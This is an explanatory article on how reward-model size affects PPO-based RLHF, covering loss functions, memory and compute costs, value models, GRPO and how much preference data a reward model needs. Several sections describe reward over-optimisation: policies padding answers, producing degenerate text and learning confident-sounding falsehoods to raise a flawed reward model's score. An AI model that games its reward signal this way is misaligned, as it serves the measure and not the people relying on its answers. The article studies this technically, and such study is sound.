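# Reward model size in PPO-based RLHF: cost, preference data and over-optimisation

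## Reward models and how PPO uses them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF within a longer series of training stages, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF deals mostly with qualities that such programs cannot check, such as tone, format, and preferences that people find hard to write down as a rule.

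The reward model and the policy don't have to be the same size. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in versions of up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) but used reward models of 6 billion, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A small reward model takes less compute to run. But training rewards the policy for outputs the reward model mistakenly scores highly just as much as for outputs that deserve those scores.

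### One training cycle

InstructGPT's training starts from a pretrained language model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 OpenAI contractors wrote example answers, and the model learned to predict them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.

For the second stage, the contractors ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields preference pairs, made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Four ranked responses yield six pairs, and nine yield 36. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

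In the last stage, the policy generates responses to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy. No person reads or labels the responses, so human judgement affects the policy only through the reward model. Developers can repeat the second and third stages, collecting new comparisons from the latest policy, but most of OpenAI's comparisons came from the supervised models. The reward model therefore learned largely from text produced before PPO changed the policy.

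### From a language model to a score

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer converts that list into one number for every token in the vocabulary. Those numbers determine which token comes next. To build a reward model, developers replace this final layer with a much smaller one that converts the hidden state into a single number. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, uses only the number at the special token that marks the end of a response. The layer also produces a number at every earlier token, but training doesn't use those numbers, so they are not meaningful scores (in this reproduction they were almost always negative). A response that never ends has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave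 such responses a fixed score of −1, which also taught the policy to finish its responses.

The new layer needs only one weight for each number in the hidden state, plus perhaps a constant. Almost all of a reward model's parameters therefore belong to the underlying language model, and "reward model size" means the size of that language model. Developers often start from the fine-tuned policy, which makes the reward model and the policy the same size, but they can use any other pretrained model.

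Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a single underlying strength and that the better of two responses wins with a probability that depends on the gap between them. Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score of response y to prompt x. The predicted probability that response A beats response B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

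and the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the response that the labeller actually chose:

loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected)

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the gap is 1.0, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69. The gradient that widens the gap is equal in size to the probability the model still gives to the rejected response. It falls from 0.27 at a gap of 1.0 to below 0.05 at a gap of 3.0, so pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently contribute little to training.

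The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same 73%, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a raw score of 4 from one reward model is not necessarily better than a 3 from another. Huang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries average zero.

The usual check on a finished reward model is its static accuracy, the share of preference pairs in a fixed test set that it orders correctly. Guessing gives 50%. OpenAI's reward model reached 72.4% on the preferences of labellers whose judgements it had trained on and 69.6% on those of other labellers. In the summarisation reproduction, Huang and colleagues measured 62.8% for a reward model of 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion. Their test set was hard because its summaries came from 241 different pairings of models,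 compared with 47 in the training data. The second increase in model size raised accuracy about half as much as the first.

### What PPO does with the score

PPO does not maximise the reward model's score alone. The reward for a response is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a frozen copy of it from before PPO, the reference model. It measures how far training has moved the policy. For a sampled response one takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it, subtracts the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives it, and averages over many responses. The unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a response that has become about 2.7 times as probable as it was at the start. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Huang and colleagues used 0.05, at which a KL distance of 20 nats cancels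 one full point of score.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, describe two functions of the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling too early on one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The second function matters more for reward model size, because a reward model's scores are most reliable on text like its training data.

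PPO therefore has to coordinate four models.

| Model | What it does during PPO | Does PPO train it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates the responses | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the starting probabilities for the KL term | No |
| Reward model | Scores each complete response | No |
| Value model | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come | Yes |

PPO uses a value model, or critic, because a single score at the end of a response doesn't show which tokens deserve the credit. At each token, PPO compares the reward that followed with the value model's prediction. The difference is called the advantage. If the prediction was 1.5 and the reward was 2.3, the advantage is 0.8, and the update makes that token more likely in that context. A negative advantage makes it less likely. Real implementations blend these differences over several tokens to reduce noise. OpenAI and Huang and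 colleagues both start the value model as a copy of the reward model, so in their setups the choice of reward model size determines the size of two of the four networks.

PPO's defining feature is a limit on each update. The algorithm computes the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that generated the batch. It then clips the objective so that pushing this ratio outside a narrow band brings no further gain. Huang and colleagues set the band at 0.8 to 1.2, so if a token has a positive advantage and a probability of 0.10, that batch provides no incentive to raise the probability above 0.12. The next batch measures the ratio from the new probability, so clipping slows the policy's movement but doesn't keep it near its starting point. Only the KL penalty compares the current policy with the one training began from.

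Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops PPO's value model and instead compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. Online direct preference optimisation (online DPO) replaces PPO altogether. The policy generates new pairs of responses, a reward model or another judge picks the better one in each pair, and training raises its probability relative to the other.

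### When the score and the quality diverge

Suppose a reward model overrates long answers by 0.2 points for every 50 extra words, whatever the words are. It could easily learn this bias from its data, since preferred summaries in the summarisation set had a median length of 32 tokens and rejected ones 30. On a fixed test set of answers of similar length, the bias would rarely reverse the order of a pair, so static accuracy would hardly suffer. But PPO reinforces whatever raises the score. An answer padded with 250 superfluous words gains a full point, the same gap that separated the two responses in the worked example. If the padding adds little to the KL penalty, the policy will drift towards padded answers, which score higher but are worse for the reader.

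Over-optimisation occurs when the score that training optimises keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Studying it requires two scores. The proxy reward comes from the reward model that training optimises against. The gold reward comes from a stronger evaluator that stands in for true quality and is not used in the optimisation.

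Human judgement would be the natural gold standard, but it is expensive to collect at every step of many training runs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both scores. The gold reward at first rose along with the proxy reward, then fell as the proxy reward kept climbing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design with a newer gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The weakness of this design is that the gold model can be flawed too, and any flaw it passes on to the proxies through its labels, such as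 a bias towards long answers, will not show up as over-optimisation.

These experiments also use best-of-n sampling, a simpler way than PPO to optimise against a reward model. It generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. A larger n means stronger selection, but also more chances to pick a bad response with an inflated score. The standard formula for the KL distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Studying best-of-n takes little compute because it needs no training run, and it avoids the instabilities of PPO.

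Over-optimisation also occurs in ordinary training. Huang and colleagues made four PPO runs with models of 1 billion parameters, and two of them drifted to KL distances of around 50 and 85 nats. With β at 0.05, the KL penalties were roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points, yet both runs ended with a higher total reward, the quantity PPO maximises, even after the penalty was subtracted. Their summaries had degenerated into strings of words run together without spaces, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred them to the human-written summaries less than 20% of the time.

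The 1-billion-parameter reward models were a poor match for the judge even before PPO. GPT-3.5 agreed with them on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% for the 2.8-billion models and 77% for the largest. But the policy in those runs was equally small, because Huang and colleagues enlarged all the models together, as one would when reproducing a recipe. Their comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a weak reward model from that of a weak policy.

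Using a reward model with far fewer parameters than the policy saves memory and computation, since the reward model must score every response that PPO generates. The possible losses are harder to determine. A smaller model may rank fewer pairs correctly on a fixed test set, and its scores may also become unreliable sooner once the policy begins to produce text unlike anything in the preference data. Accuracy on the test set measures the first loss directly but gives only indirect evidence about the second.

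## What a larger reward model costs in PPO training

InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives two reasons for not using a 175-billion-parameter reward model. Models of that size trained less stably, and running one alongside an equally large value model would have greatly increased the compute that PPO needed. Using the same size of reward model throughout also made the policies easier to compare.

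OpenAI found that the 175-billion-parameter reward models could reach a lower validation loss, the loss on preference pairs outside the training data. The 6-billion-parameter models, however, trained stably across a wide range of learning rates, which set the size of each update. Changing the final model's learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. The number of passes over the data mattered much more, because more than one pass quickly led to overfitting.

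The appendix adds that in preliminary experiments the 6-billion-parameter reward models "led to equally strong PPO models". This is the most important sentence in the paper for anyone choosing a reward model size, but it comes without scores, a number of runs or a definition of "strong". OpenAI noticed no loss in early tests, but that doesn't show there was none.

### Why unstable training mattered

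A reward model that is unstable to train may still be usable if it only has to give scores. PPO doesn't change the reward model's weights, so developers can train it several times beforehand and keep the best version. Instability was a problem for OpenAI because it also initialized the value model from those weights, and PPO keeps training the value model throughout the run.

A poor value model distorts the updates to the policy. If a response receives a reward of 2.3, a forecast of 1.5 leads PPO to make the token more likely, but a forecast of 3.0 gives an advantage of −0.7, and PPO makes the same token less likely. A network that was hard to train on a fixed set of preference pairs is a risky choice for the value model, because the correct forecasts keep changing as PPO updates the policy.

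Initialising the value model as a copy of the reward model is attractive because both turn text into a number that reflects quality. Huang and colleagues describe a trained value model as in effect a reward model for each token. In one of their examples, the reward model gives a score of 4.5 at the final token, and the only earlier rewards are small KL penalties. The value model has to predict the 4.5 from unfinished text. The copy can't do this at first, because the reward model was trained to score only complete responses, but it already contains much of the information needed.

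*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) compared a value model that started from the reward model with one that started from the supervised fine-tuned model. The first had larger errors for the first few iterations of PPO, but smaller ones after about 20, and it led to higher rewards for the policy. The developers also trained the value model for 50 iterations with the policy frozen, so that its early errors could not affect the policy. The comparison is evidence that starting from the reward model's weights helps PPO raise the reward model's score, but it does not show whether the answers improved by the same amount.

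### Memory

A parameter that PPO trains takes eight times as much memory as one it leaves frozen. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting very large models into the memory of many processors, gives a figure of 16 bytes per trained parameter, assuming the common combination of mixed precision (16-bit arithmetic backed by 32-bit copies) and Adam, the standard optimiser. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same rule and breaks it down into 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy and 8 for the two running averages that Adam maintains. A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes, for its weight.

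OpenAI trained InstructGPT with this combination, so the rule gives an estimate for a policy of 175 billion parameters. The figures below are calculated from the rule and are not OpenAI's.

| Model | Bytes per parameter | With 6B reward and value models | With 175B reward and value models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (175B) | 16 | 2,800 GB | 2,800 GB |
| Reference model (175B) | 2 | 350 GB | 350 GB |
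| Reward model | 2 | 12 GB | 350 GB |
| Value model | 16 | 96 GB | 2,800 GB |
| Total | | 3,258 GB | 6,300 GB |

The smaller pair saves about 3.0 terabytes of memory, and the value model accounts for 89% of that. The setup with the smaller pair needs at least 41 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, and the other needs at least 79. Both would need more in practice, because the rule leaves out the intermediate results a network stores while processing a batch of text.

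The reward model itself needs only 338 GB more memory when it grows from 6 to 175 billion parameters. Most of the extra memory is therefore for the value model, which OpenAI's recipe enlarged along with the reward model.

### Compute and time

A forward pass, in which a network processes text without learning from it, takes about 2N operations per token for a network of N parameters, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about 6N operations per token, because after the forward pass it takes about 4N more to work out how to change the weights.

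During PPO, the policy generates each token (2N operations, where N is the model's parameter count) and later trains on it (6N). The value model makes a prediction (2N) and trains on the result (6N). The reference and reward models each make one forward pass (2N). With a 175-billion-parameter policy and the smaller reward and value models, the policy uses 1,400 billion operations per token, the reference model 350 billion, the value model 48 billion and the reward model 12 billion, for a total of 1,810 billion. With the larger reward and value models, the total is 3,500 billion, and the value model accounts for 80% of the increase. These counts assume that PPO trains on each batch once, as OpenAI did. Repeated passes would further raise the policy and value model's share of the total.

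PPO itself would therefore have taken almost twice as much compute. The proportional increase for InstructGPT's whole reinforcement learning stage would have been smaller, because OpenAI mixed in pretraining text to keep the policy from getting worse on public benchmarks. It used eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated. If those examples filled the models' context of about 2,000 tokens, they took some 50 of the 60 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI reports for the 175-billion-parameter run (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day). In that case, the larger reward and value models would have added at most about 10 petaflop/s-days. Pretraining GPT-3, the model that InstructGPT started from, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

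Operation counts also exaggerate how much time the scoring takes. A policy generates each token from the ones before it, so a 500-token response requires 500 forward passes in sequence. For each pass, the accelerators must read all of the policy's weights from memory, 350 GB for a 175-billion-parameter model. They do little arithmetic with each weight, so they spend much of the time waiting for data. The reward model processes all 500 tokens of the finished response in parallel, in one pass, and reads its weights once. Generating many responses together narrows the gap, because each read of the policy's weights is then used for more tokens, but the 500 steps must still run in sequence.

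This advantage disappears if a generative reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because it then has to produce tokens one by one, as the policy does.

An ordinary reward model can add very little compute when the policy reasons at length before answering and the reward model reads only the answer. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained open models at Nvidia and passed only the final answer to the reward model. Suppose a policy writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. At 8N operations per token, the policy takes 36,000N operations. A reward model of the same size takes 1,000N to read only the answer, or less than 3% as many. If it read the reasoning too, it would take 25% as many.

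### When the value model has its own size, or disappears

PPO does not require the value model to be a copy of the reward model that does the scoring. A developer could train a large reward model for the scores and a small one on the same preference pairs, then start the value model from the small one. A larger reward model would then not require a larger value model. GRPO removes the value model altogether. Both changes greatly reduce the extra compute needed for a larger reward model, as the same arithmetic shows for a 175-billion-parameter policy.

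| Value model | Memory when the reward model grows from 6B to 175B | Billions of operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with the reward model | 3.26 → 6.30 TB (+93%) | 1,810 → 3,500 (+93%) |
| Stays at 6B | 3.26 → 3.60 TB (+10%) | 1,810 → 2,148 (+19%) |
| None (GRPO) | 3.16 → 3.50 TB (+11%) | 1,762 → 2,100 (+19%) |

*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested a small value model on mathematics problems. Training with a value model of 0.6 billion parameters improved a policy of 8 billion, but PPO with a full-size value model did better. The researchers attribute the gap to the small model's inaccurate predictions, since rewards came only at the end of a response and the model had little familiarity with the long chains of reasoning that larger models produce.

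Adding a second small value model and averaging the two predictions barely helped at first. Both models came from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data, so they made nearly the same errors. Liu and colleagues then split the responses to each prompt between the two models. With this change, two 1.7-billion-parameter value models guided a 14-billion-parameter policy better than a single full-size value model did, at least when PPO reused each batch of responses for several updates. Peak memory fell by 20%, less than the parameter counts would suggest, and each training step took about 20 seconds less. Mathematics is a favourable setting for this test because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. A small value model might be less accurate at predicting reward model scores that depend on tone or tact.

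*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and presented its removal of the value model as a way to cut training resources. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) makes the same case for large runs, on the grounds that a value model is usually about as big as the policy. It acknowledges that PPO can match GRPO after suitable tuning, but that tuning takes compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that dropping the value model frees close to half of a run's memory. This is consistent with the calculated saving of 44% for four models of 175 billion parameters each. For OpenAI's actual setup, which had a value model of 6 billion parameters, the saving would have been only 3%.

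In exchange, GRPO needs several responses to each prompt. Lambert notes that developers often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with PPO. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the typical number at 64 or more and concludes that GRPO replaces a shortage of memory with a shortage of generation capacity. The number varies a good deal, however, and Wang and colleagues used eight. The reward model must score every response, so scoring takes more compute as the group size grows, unless the developer uses fewer prompts.

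PPO's value model may come back into use. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few responses. GRPO caught up as the batches grew, and in some settings it overtook PPO versions that relied heavily on the value model's forecasts. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter policy, GRPO matched the PPO version that relied least on those forecasts at 256 responses per update. On long tasks in a computer terminal, with a 4-billion-parameter policy, it needed about 2,000. After accounting for compute, the study found the value model worth using mainly in small-budget runs. All of these tasks had rewards that a program could calculate, so the study does not settle the trade-off for RLHF. It suggests, though, that OpenAI's compute argument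 could regain some force where responses are so long that large batches require a lot of compute.

OpenAI's stability argument also changes if the value model starts from another network or does not exist, because the reward model then only needs to be good at scoring. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model may sometimes fail, but that means repeating the training run, and the failure does not carry over into PPO.

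Moving the reward model off the training accelerators reduces the memory problem further. Because PPO never updates it, the reward model can run on a separate machine that receives finished responses and returns one number for each. Scoring still requires compute, and the policy's accelerators may stand idle while they wait, but their memory no longer limits the size of the reward model. *OR Else* (2026) used this idea on a small scale to fit its experiments on a single graphics processor. It kept the reward model in the computer's ordinary memory while the policy generated responses and learned from them, so the reward model took up space on the graphics processor only during scoring. Ensembles of reward models benefit too, since each additional member adds only frozen weights and forward passes.

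Recent projects differ widely in how large they make the reward model relative to the policy. Wang and colleagues used a reward model of 72 billion parameters to train policies of 8 and 14 billion, whereas OpenAI's reward model was smaller than its policy. They ran GRPO, which needs no value model, in verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, and removed the KL penalty, so they needed no reference model either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, each with a reward model of the same size. A reward model that small takes little memory, and keeping the sizes equal leaves the researchers one fewer variable to consider.

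### The case for a reward model as large as the policy

A reward model that takes little compute to run is of little use if it can't detect the policy's errors. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an open family of chat models, addresses this concern. Meta started its reward models from chat model checkpoints so that they would have the knowledge the chat model had acquired in pretraining. The report argues that an information mismatch between the two could otherwise lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

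Suppose users ask what year two countries signed an obscure treaty. Labellers look up the answer and mark the correct response as better. If pretraining gave the reward model no information about the treaty, the model cannot learn to prefer the correct year, but it can learn that preferred answers tend to sound certain and name a precise date. PPO will then encourage certainty and precise dates, whether or not the dates are right. A policy with the correct year stored in its weights would get no extra reward for giving it.

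For this argument, a reward model's size matters only as far as it brings knowledge. Starting the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint gives them the same size and pretraining, but also the same gaps in knowledge. If the pretraining data contained a popular falsehood, a reward model built from the policy may well score that falsehood highly, while an unrelated model could catch it. Some errors also take little knowledge to detect. A small model can learn to recognise an answer that repeats itself or ignores the question, even if it could not have written a good one.

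A large reward model also required less extra compute in Meta's training than it would have in OpenAI's, which partly explains why the reports on InstructGPT and *Llama 2* reach opposite conclusions. Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model, using only rejection sampling until the fourth and adding PPO after that. Rejection sampling applies best-of-n and then fine-tunes the policy on the winning responses. It has no value model, so a large reward model adds only the compute needed for scoring. Meta ran rejection sampling only with its 70-billion-parameter policy and trained the smaller chat models on the responses it selected.

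InstructGPT's results offer some evidence against a strong version of Meta's concern. OpenAI tested its models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the supervised 175-billion-parameter model gave true and informative answers 27% of the time, which rose to 75% after PPO against the 6-billion reward model. The 1.3-billion and 6-billion policies reached 52% and 57% with the same reward model, so the only policy larger than the reward model gained the most. The pattern was less clear when the prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" unless they were certain. The largest policy then rose only from 26% to 38%, and the smallest did better than the other two.

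So a small reward model can make a much larger policy more truthful. But TruthfulQA tests Meta's argument only loosely, because a model can avoid many popular misconceptions by being cautious, while the treaty example concerns facts that only the larger model has learned. A direct test would train the same policy once with a small reward model and once with a large one, then compare how often each version gets such facts wrong.

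*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) instead holds the judge fixed and enlarges the policy from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, larger policies achieved higher quality, as measured by a separate gold model. When the judge did reason first, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak, but its quality began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest were still near their best when the recorded training ended. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment does not establish this as the cause. They may simply learn faster and so pass through the same stages in fewer steps. Either way, a developer who enlarges the policy and keeps the old judge should expect to check quality earlier and more often, which adds work that counts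 of memory and operations leave out.

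## How much preference data a reward model needs

A developer who picks a small reward model to save memory can try to make up for its lower accuracy by training it on more human comparisons. Collecting comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time in OpenAI's project on summarising Reddit posts, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). But a developer collects comparisons only once, while a larger reward model takes extra compute in every PPO run. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy each extra comparison adds. Estimates of that differ widely, and projects count their data in different units.

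### Prompts, responses, pairs and labels

The size of a preference dataset can mean its number of prompts, responses per prompt, preference pairs or labels. A label is one person's verdict on one pair, so a pair judged by three people has three labels.

InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts have four to nine ranked responses each, which gives 132,000 to 297,000 responses and 198,000 to about 1.2 million pairs. The size of the dataset therefore depends on whether one counts prompts, responses or pairs.

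A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, because each response pairs with K−1 others and the product K(K−1) counts every pair twice. Nine responses therefore yield 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs.

Most of those 36 pairs follow from the others. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, then A also ranks above C. In a ranking of nine responses, the eight pairs of neighbours determine the other 28. Thirty-six independent choices between two equally likely options would carry 36 bits of information. A ranking of nine responses carries at most log₂ 362,880 ≈ 18.5 bits, because there are 362,880 possible orders.

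| Responses ranked | Pairs | Possible orders | Most information in the ranking | Bits per response read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 bit | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 bits | 1.1 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 bits | 2.1 |

Ranking still makes good use of a labeller's time, which is why OpenAI chose it. The labeller reads the prompt once, and a ranking of nine yields about four times as much information per response as a single pair. These estimates are upper limits, since a labeller ordering nine similar answers may place several almost at random.

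The overlap also explains why OpenAI's reward model overfit when the pairs were shuffled. When labellers rank nine responses, each response belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs through the training data, so a single pass can update the model eight times on the same response. By the later updates, the model can lower its loss by recognising a response that won before, without learning why labellers liked it.

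When the model processes all of a prompt's pairs together, the 36 pairs contribute to a single update, and no response appears again later in the pass. The loss is an average over a prompt's pairs, so a prompt with nine responses counts the same as one with four, even though it supplies six times as many pairs. This method also saves compute, because the reward model processes each response once instead of once for every pair it belongs to. Validation accuracy and loss both improved considerably.

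A dataset can also draw on too narrow a group of labellers. To test this for InstructGPT, OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the judgements of four groups and tested them on the fifth, then rotated the groups and repeated the procedure with three random seeds. The reward models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labellers with 69.6%. The small gap suggests that the models had learned mostly preferences that the labellers shared, and only a little that was peculiar to individuals. However, all of these labellers had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so the gap could be larger for people with quite different tastes.

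### The first few thousand comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied both the size of the reward model and the amount of data in experiments where a gold model labelled the comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Larger reward models did not need substantially fewer examples to do better than guessing, although one would expect them to, since pretraining has given them more to build on. The paper warns that this result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of the setup, so 2,000 examples is a poor figure for planning a project. The labels were also unusually clean, because the response that the gold model scored higher always won. Human labellers make mistakes and disagree, which would tend to raise the number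 of examples needed.

The models trained on little data were limited by the number of distinct comparisons, not the number of updates. Gao and colleagues checked this by running four epochs, or passes, over the same comparisons, and the gold score after optimisation did not change. One epoch on four times as many comparisons, which takes the same number of updates, did substantially better.

Other projects also found that a second pass over the data helps little. OpenAI's InstructGPT reward models overfitted after one epoch, and Wang and colleagues tried longer schedules for their 72-billion-parameter reward model but got the best results from one epoch. Repetition harmed the InstructGPT models but simply didn't help in Gao and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the labels differed. A model trained several times on the same human judgements can memorise the mistakes among them, and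 the gold model's labels contained none.

With a reward model of only 12 million parameters, training on more comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, under both PPO and best-of-n. The trend was less regular than the one for reward model size. Gao and colleagues hypothesise that two reward models with the same validation loss will be equally robust to optimisation, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss.

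This would help anyone with a small reward model, who could keep adding data until its loss matched that of a larger one. The paper calls its evidence for the hypothesis weak. It compares validation loss with the gold score that best-of-n reached at n = 1,000, but does not repeat the comparison with PPO, which can lead a policy to produce text that best-of-n would hardly ever select.

### Trading data against size

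For its summarisation project, OpenAI trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human-labelled comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

If both trends hold, doubling the reward model's size raises accuracy as much as 1.8 / 1.1 = 1.64 doublings of the data. A developer who halves the reward model would therefore need about 2^1.64 = 3.1 times as many comparisons to keep the same accuracy.

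Shrinking the reward model from 6.7 billion parameters to 1.3 billion amounts to 2.4 halvings, which lowers accuracy by 4.3 points. Recovering those points takes 3.9 doublings of the data, or nearly 15 times as much. A project that had 64,000 comparisons for the larger model would need about 940,000 for the smaller one. OpenAI never trained on close to that many, so the trend may well have flattened long before that point.

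Because the published figures are rounded, the factor of 3.1 could be anything from 2.9 to 3.4. The calculation also makes three stronger assumptions. The first is that each doubling adds the same number of points, although accuracy cannot rise forever when labellers disagree. The second is that extra data helps small and large models equally. The third is that a point of accuracy is equally useful under PPO whether it came from data or from size, which a fixed test set cannot confirm.

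The assumption that each doubling of model size brings the same gain looks doubtful even on the same task. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction of this project, accuracy rose by about 2.8 points per doubling between 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, but by only 1.5 between 2.8 and 6.9 billion. At OpenAI's 1.1 points per doubling of data, doubling the model's size would be worth 5.7 times the data for the smaller models and 2.6 times for the larger ones. The two projects used different test sets, so the exact values mean little, but they suggest that shrinking an already small reward model is especially hard to make up for with more data.

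The two experiments on whether extra data helps small and large reward models equally reached opposite results. Gao and colleagues found that larger models generally gained more, while Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found that they gained less. Shen and colleagues trained reward models of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS and SafeRLHF). On all four, the 7-billion-parameter models improved least each time the data doubled.

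The most likely explanation is that the experiments covered different parts of the learning curve. Gao and colleagues began with so little data that every model performed at chance, and their error-free labels left plenty of room for improvement, so a larger model could pull ahead. Shen and colleagues used datasets of roughly 30,000 to 200,000 examples with ordinary, noisy labels. A 7-billion-parameter model may come close to the best achievable accuracy after a fraction of such a dataset, while a 350-million-parameter model can still improve. If so, a small reward model falls behind at first and then partly catches up as data is added. The exchange rate would then be slightly more favourable to small models with large datasets than the factor of 3.1 implies.

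The gain from doubling the data also depended heavily on the dataset. For SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it averaged between 2.4 and 4.7 points depending on the model, or two to four times OpenAI's figure for summaries. Models needed at least half of SafeRLHF to get above 95% of their final accuracy, whereas 10% to 25% was enough, depending on the model, with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

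### When more of the same data stops helping

All of these gains are on test pairs from the same source as the training pairs. Shen and colleagues also tested their models on RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs that covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Adding data often didn't improve the RewardBench score and sometimes lowered it. Training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave a higher score than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

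The best dataset depended on the category. UltraFeedback led on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety, and more data from the other sources did not close the gap in those categories. Judgements about when an assistant should refuse a request contain very little information about which of two proofs has an error, so adding more of them does not teach a reward model to compare proofs.

Shen and colleagues conclude that a small sample of a dataset may be enough, and recommend that anyone who releases a new dataset report how much better the whole is than 10% to 25% of it. They also note, as a counterexample, that Meta's reward models for *Llama 2* were still becoming more accurate at 2.9 million examples. Both findings can be true if additional examples add more new material in some datasets than in others.

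More data from the same source also tends to preserve that source's biases. OpenAI asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether its 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited versions higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as other people preferred them (84.1%). When the edits shortened the summary, however, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The model was biased towards longer summaries, but this barely showed in its overall accuracy. The natural remedy is to add pairs in which the shorter response wins, but another random batch may contain few of them.

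Wang and colleagues had a similar problem in mind when they built their training data, which contained only 82,000 preference pairs for a 72-billion-parameter reward model. About 10,000 pairs came from HelpSteer2, an open dataset with human ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Another 36,000 came from HelpSteer3, after the researchers removed 4,000 pairs whose responses labellers considered about equally good. The remaining 36,000 or so were synthetic.

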